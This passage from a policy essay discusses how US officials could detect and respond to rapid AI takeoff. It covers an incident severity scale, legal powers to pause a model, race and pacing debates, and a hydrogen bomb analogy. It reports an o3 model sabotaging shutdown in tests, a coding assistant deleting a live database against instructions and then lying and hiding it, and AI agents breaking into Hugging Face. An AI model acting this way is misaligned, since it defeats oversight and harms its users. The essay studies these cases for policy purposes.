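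| Drift in the model or its behaviour | Changes to the model that nobody logged |

In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Telling models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. These experiments show that models can resist shutdown in a test, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

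IST's scale has six levels. At Level 0, nobody has seen any of the indicators, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and people can't contain the damage.

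Real incidents are hard to place on the scale. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. As an isolated incident in real use, this belongs at Level 2. But IST sees both deception and a basic form of self-preservation in it, and two indicators in the same system point to Level 3. The assistant also hid what it had done and caused measurable harm, both of which are listed under Level 4. The scale joins many of its conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear how many must be met.

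The break-in at Hugging Face is similarly hard to classify. The agents were in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but they attacked a real company.

The scale also doesn't specify which official sets the level or what anyone must do when it rises. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say what the level was when they wrote, and they leave detailed responses to later publications. They compare their scale to DEFCON, the US military's readiness scale, but DEFCON works because commanders know what to do when the level changes.

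For anyone worried about takeoff, a bigger gap is that the scale covers "recursive self-improvement" only as a form of drift, in which a system modifies itself without approval. If a company deliberately lets AI run its research, and the AI does exactly what the company wants, all seven indicators could be absent. Officials should track the speed of research separately, using measures such as how much computing power AI agents direct.

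### From a signal to a decision

Suppose that in March 2027 the share of a company's experiments chosen by AI rises from 40% to 85% in eight weeks. The company's evaluators think the pace of progress has roughly tripled. No AI has escaped, and nobody has broken a rule.

| Step | What could happen | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices | It measures the change and tells its directors | No federal duty to measure it |
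| Officials find out | The company tells CAISSI, the NSA or Clayton | None; federal reporting is voluntary |
| Officials check | CAISSI tests the model and asks for research records | Voluntary testing agreements; no clear duty to hand over the records |
| Somebody calls a meeting | Clayton assembles the force, if it still exists | The president can convene his advisers without a new law |
| Officials restrict the model | The NSA designates it, or Commerce limits foreign access | Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability; export controls need not stop research at home |
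| Officials order a pause | The president or a cabinet secretary tells the company to stop | No law that clearly allows it; the bills with emergency powers were still proposals in November |

The government can act without a specific law. A request from the president might be enough, since OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 when the administration asked. The president could also try to revive Biden's reporting requirement, if the necessary Defense Production Act powers remain in force. But a company that expected to win a race might refuse to pause. An improvised order also might not last long, since Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic in 17 days.

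Government lawyers should write down now which legal powers cover a model that a company uses only internally. If none do, Congress needs to know before a crisis.

The plan should also tie each signal to a person and a deadline. For example, if a company's agents begin directing twice as much computing power, CAISSI could interview its researchers within five working days. If the interviews and records suggest that progress has doubled, the head of CAISSI could brief Clayton and congressional leaders within 48 hours. If the company can't say what its agents are running, Wiles could ask its chief executive the same day to stop those runs. The company could refuse any of these requests, but officials wouldn't spend the first week deciding who should make them. A false alarm that led only to interviews and a briefing would take a few days of work.

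### Steps that make sense under any forecast

Officials don't have to agree on when AGI will arrive before they prepare. On 18 September 2025, about 80 people met at the US Capitol to discuss "no-regrets" steps, which would be useful whether AI progress turned out to be fast or slow. They included Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, as well as experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) turned the discussion into six options for the government:

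- Define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automate research, and agree on signs that it is getting close.
- Build the government's own capacity to test AI and set safety standards for high-risk uses.
- Run regular war games and write contingency plans.
- Set up trusted channels for companies to report incidents and emerging risks.
- Create a hub to coordinate agencies, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.
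- Work more closely with allies, especially those that help to make AI chips.

The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, and participants did not necessarily endorse any of the options. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, funded and co-hosted the event.

The first option is harder than it sounds, because speakers described AGI in very different ways. One spoke of "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power, another of "deception machines" that would leave governments unsure what was true, and a third of a system that could "automate the process of automation". Each would need different warning signs, and the third is the most relevant to takeoff.

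The reporting channel could conflict with what Clayton's group is doing. The Federation of American Scientists wants companies to be able to report worrying behaviour without fear of unclear or punitive responses. Clayton and his vice chairs have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of the vice chairs heads the FTC, which can sue companies. So a company's lawyers may well advise it to report only what it has to.

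A partial solution comes from aviation, where American pilots can report mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. CAISI could receive near-miss reports on similar terms, but cases of serious harm would still go to law enforcement.

I doubt a new coordination hub belongs on a list of steps nobody would regret. The government already has Clayton's force, the Pentagon committee, a Justice Department task force, CAISSI and the NSA's security centre, and a sixth body could make it even less clear who is in charge. It would be simpler to turn the force into a small permanent office when its 120 days run out, and have Congress set its duties and budget.

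### Planning for the wrong future

Detailed scenarios help officials find gaps, but they can also make one future seem much more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's answer was more than three times as high because the invasion made the story easier to believe, even though both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

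An official who spends a day rehearsing a takeoff in an American laboratory could make the same mistake. Speakers at the Capitol meeting stressed that China was prioritizing spreading AI through its existing industries over reaching AGI first. A plan built only around one decisive breakthrough would be little help if cheap, fairly capable AI spread everywhere instead. IST's working group also thought people might lose control gradually, as AI systems gained influence over many small decisions, in which case there might be no single event to prompt an emergency meeting.

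Officials should plan for takeoff even though other outcomes are possible. They could test each proposed measure against four futures: a fast takeoff, a plateau, a gradual loss of control and the theft of a leading model. A list of 24-hour contacts at every frontier company would be useful in all four and cost almost nothing, so officials should compile it first. They should then prepare a plan to shut down a company's data centres, which might be essential in one future and useless in the others.

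## Does better understanding lead to better decisions?

Officials who understand frontier AI better might not make better decisions about it, although hiring testers, requiring reports and rehearsing a crisis all rest on the assumption that they will. An official who becomes convinced that superintelligence is near could decide to get it first whatever the consequences, use what he learns against opponents, or adopt the opinions of the companies that taught him. He could also do nothing. Some of the IST survey's respondents put the risk of catastrophe above the level they would accept, yet federal policy still favours speed.

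### Belief can speed up a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China does. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The commissioners took the AI companies' plans more seriously than almost anyone else in Washington, and concluded that the US should develop AGI faster.

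Mike Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios that it would work through contracts with AI companies. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. His answer addressed who should own AGI, but not whether its owner could control it. An official who knows only that AGI would be powerful has a reason to race. Learning how poorly anyone can control it would give him a reason to hesitate, so more understanding might help. But he could accept both points and still race because he thinks a reckless rival would be worse.

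Belief in superintelligence doesn't always lead to support for a race. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors opposed the commission's plan because China might respond with sabotage or cyberattacks. They hoped this threat would deter every country from trying to build superintelligence alone. Experts at RAND thought this was too optimistic, because cloud computing leaves no single site to attack, and rivals struggled to judge each other's progress even on nuclear weapons. Although he opposed a government race, Alexandr Wang, one of the co-authors, now takes part in a commercial one as the leader of Meta's AI work.

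Keeping officials ignorant wouldn't prevent a race, since the companies started theirs before the government understood it. Ignorance can also encourage racing. Kuiken wanted the government to assume that China could surprise it at any time. In the late 1950s, many American politicians similarly feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had far fewer than they feared. This removed one bad reason for the arms race, but leaders had others, and the United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

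### Who gets to use the information

In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). In the same post, which the conservative site Townhall prints in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) connects his remark about guardrails to his 2016 slogan, "I alone can fix it."

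A president with that attitude could exploit a detailed file on every frontier company, and understanding AI perfectly would only make him better at it. He would know which company was about to pull ahead and which incidents it least wanted prosecutors to see. He might also learn of a model worth keeping for the government's own use.

But the companies already have this kind of power. In January, as Axios reported, Amodei called AI companies themselves a risk, because they control the data centres, know best how to use the models and may be able to influence hundreds of millions of users. If officials stay ignorant, unelected executives keep that power.

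Congress faced a similar problem after President Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against his opponents. In 1976, it restricted who could see tax returns but let the IRS keep collecting them. A president who wants to see someone's return now has to sign the request personally, and a congressional committee receives reports of such requests. An AI law could likewise let CAISI's staff read detailed company records but give the White House only a summary of trends and serious incidents, and send the same summary to both parties' leaders in Congress.

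Such limits would be hard to enforce, because a company might never find out that an official had used its secrets to help a rival. By contrast, Anthropic knew about the Pentagon's measures against it and could sue, and a court quickly blocked them.

### Learning from the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, often because it depends on that industry for information and staff. The companies that could best teach officials about takeoff have a lot of money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share sale, and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand, even as their leaders called for a slower pace. China's Fudan University has published an analysis of the commercial interests behind Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*,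 an earlier essay that describes AI as outpacing political institutions. Those interests are a fair subject for analysis, but a Chinese state university is hardly neutral about an American company that supports chip controls.

Slowing down could benefit the leading companies, because they would keep their lead if everyone slowed by the same amount. Amodei also wants competitors to agree on limits to the pace of progress. In most industries, regulators would suspect a cartel if competitors made such an agreement, and he acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

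Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, he cites the risk models that financial firms developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he once chaired. The SEC's experience with such models gives reason for concern. In 2004 it set up a voluntary programme that let the five largest investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. In 2008 one of them failed, two agreed to sell themselves to other banks, and two moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman at the time closed the programme and said the crisis had made it clear that voluntary regulation does not work.

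The danger of capture is a reason for officials to know more, provided they don't learn all of it from the companies. CAISI's own tests let it contradict Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2, but officials still depend on the companies for most of what they know about automated AI research.

### Can officials wait until they are sure?

If officials respond to these risks by learning slowly and acting only on strong evidence, they might act too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues that by the time the evidence is strong, governments might be unable to restrain AI development, even if all of them wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt, so he has a view on whether governments should restrain AI, but his paper is mostly about whether they will still be able to.

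He starts from a plan that governments might someday need. Under it, they would ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. They would also verify each other's compliance.

The plan depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Barnett says training may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running the finished model takes only a few. Inspectors can find the huge data centre needed for training, but once a dangerous model exists, they would have to watch every small group of chips that could run it. They also couldn't confirm that its developer had deleted every copy, because the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

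Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers four reversible, and three of those are political, such as company lobbying and states' refusal to accept inspections. If he is right, officials who come to understand the danger late could still change their policies but couldn't undo the training of a dangerous model.

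How fast the window is closing is much less clear. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training takes the same length of time, a model that needs 100,000 GPUs today would need 1,000 in about four years at the slowest rate and in under 14 months at the fastest. Governments might negotiate a treaty in four years, but probably not in 14 months. Small groups of chips may also benefit less than these estimates suggest, because many past improvements helped mainly at large scale.

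Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can see the point of no return in advance. That is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it would be equally true at any date and of almost any precaution, so governments also have to weigh the cost of each measure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will later want to restrain AI, and a 30% chance that waiting would make this impossible. Keeping the option open would then be worth up to 6% of the harm that restraint would prevent. (These numbers are invented.)

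Tracking where AI chips are would probably pass this test easily. Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips so that they rent computing power from a few giant companies. This is harder to justify because it would concentrate power further. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad, since it includes any model that someone could modify to help develop a harmful one. Some models that anyone can already download might qualify.

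Barnett also recognises that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it started. A government could therefore accept his whole argument and make the problem worse by stockpiling.

The administration prefers to wait for proof of harm. Townhall reports that in August the administration persuaded the G20 countries to endorse the nonbinding Carolina Principles, which reserve new rules for genuinely new, demonstrated harms. This would work reasonably well for a faulty product that its maker can recall, but if the harm comes from a model that people have already copied, the proof will come too late to recall it.

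### What the pacing dispute is about

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvements in AI capabilities, but not a halt to training. His reasons were that progress had sped up sharply since the summer as AI helped to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes that with today's models, "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

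Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with AI's dangers, according to India TV's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure US maintains lead*. Trump says there is no "second place" in the contest with China and has promised never to "stifle" AI.

The two sides disagree less than their speeches suggest. Amodei supports chip controls and doesn't want China to overtake the United States because of a slowdown, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of its lead the United States should give up for safety, and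 whether a law should require it to.

An invented example separates the facts in this dispute from the values:

| Policy | Chance of a disastrous loss of control | Chance that China gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10% | 10% |
| Pace | 5% | 25% |

Pacing lowers the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 15. On these numbers, pacing makes sense only to someone who thinks losing control would be more than three times as bad as a Chinese victory. If the American lead were large enough that pacing raised China's chance only to 12%, pacing would make sense even to someone who thought a Chinese victory twice as bad as losing control.

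Better evidence could make all four percentages more accurate, but officials would still have to judge how bad each outcome would be. The example also leaves out the harm from delaying AI's benefits. Delay can lead to deaths too, as Amodei knows from losing his father a few years before doctors could cure his disease.

People can also agree on a fact and draw opposite conclusions from it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "leading by a lot", which he gave as a reason not to do much with China. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the lead is large, but concludes that it allows the country to be careful. Better intelligence about Chinese laboratories would not settle this disagreement unless it showed that both were wrong about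 the lead.

| Position | Evidence that should weaken it | What evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Extra time doesn't make models safer, or China catches up during it | How long people should wait for AI's benefits in return for lower risk |
| Get there first | Leading companies keep losing control of their own models, or the lead is big enough to spare a year | Whether a Chinese victory would be worse than an accident |
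| No binding rules | Companies break voluntary promises, or serious incidents continue despite them | How much power a president should have to decide alone |

Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a CNBC interview in which Clayton said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms, and that the country had promoted aviation and safety at the same time. But the country did that with binding rules, such as a federal requirement, from 1926, that commercial pilots and their aircraft be licensed. Product-liability law, by contrast, usually compensates people after something has hurt them.

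Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, because the answer would show what his position rests on. If Amodei said yes, his main objection would be about China, and a reliable way to verify an agreement might change his mind. If he said no, he would have to defend his belief that companies can build this technology safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out it was wrong. Congress could similarly ask Clayton what test result would convince him that being first was making the country less safe.

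### The hydrogen bomb

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* compares the split between the AI industry and governments to the one between Robert Oppenheimer and Harry Truman. Their dispute over the hydrogen bomb is a useful test of whether better understanding leads to better decisions, because Truman's government had some of the best scientific advice in history.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the group, which included the Nobel laureates Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi. The advisers estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success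 within five years, but all eight members present advised against it. Six wanted the United States to promise never to build the bomb, while Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise.

Truman decided on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and told the commission to go ahead. His advisers had given him a sensible estimate of whether the bomb was feasible. They had also told him that building it was wrong, but the Soviet threat mattered more to him, and a better physics briefing would not have changed that.

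New facts did change the advisers' minds about the technology. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a far more promising design, and the advisers, including Oppenheimer, came to support further work. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a less advanced thermonuclear bomb nine months later.

Historians still can't say for certain whether Truman was right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. That is good evidence that the Soviet Union would not have held back. But it doesn't show that the United States needed a hydrogen bomb, since six of the advisers thought its atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

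Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, after hearings that dwelt on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Any adviser who followed the hearings had a reason to keep unpopular opinions private.

Scientific advice had more effect once political leaders shared the advisers' goal. In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They found that small underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes, were much harder to identify than tests in the air. The 1963 test ban treaty left underground tests legal, largely because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. The experts' work did much to determine what the treaty covered, though it hadn't made Kennedy and Khrushchev want one.

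AI differs from the bomb in that private companies are building it and it can act on its own. An agreement to limit AI would also be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons. Under the later START treaties, which Barnett cites, Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and inspectors could count missiles. Nobody yet knows how to confirm that a rival has deleted a model. The government would have to fund research on that problem well before it knew whether it wanted a treaty.
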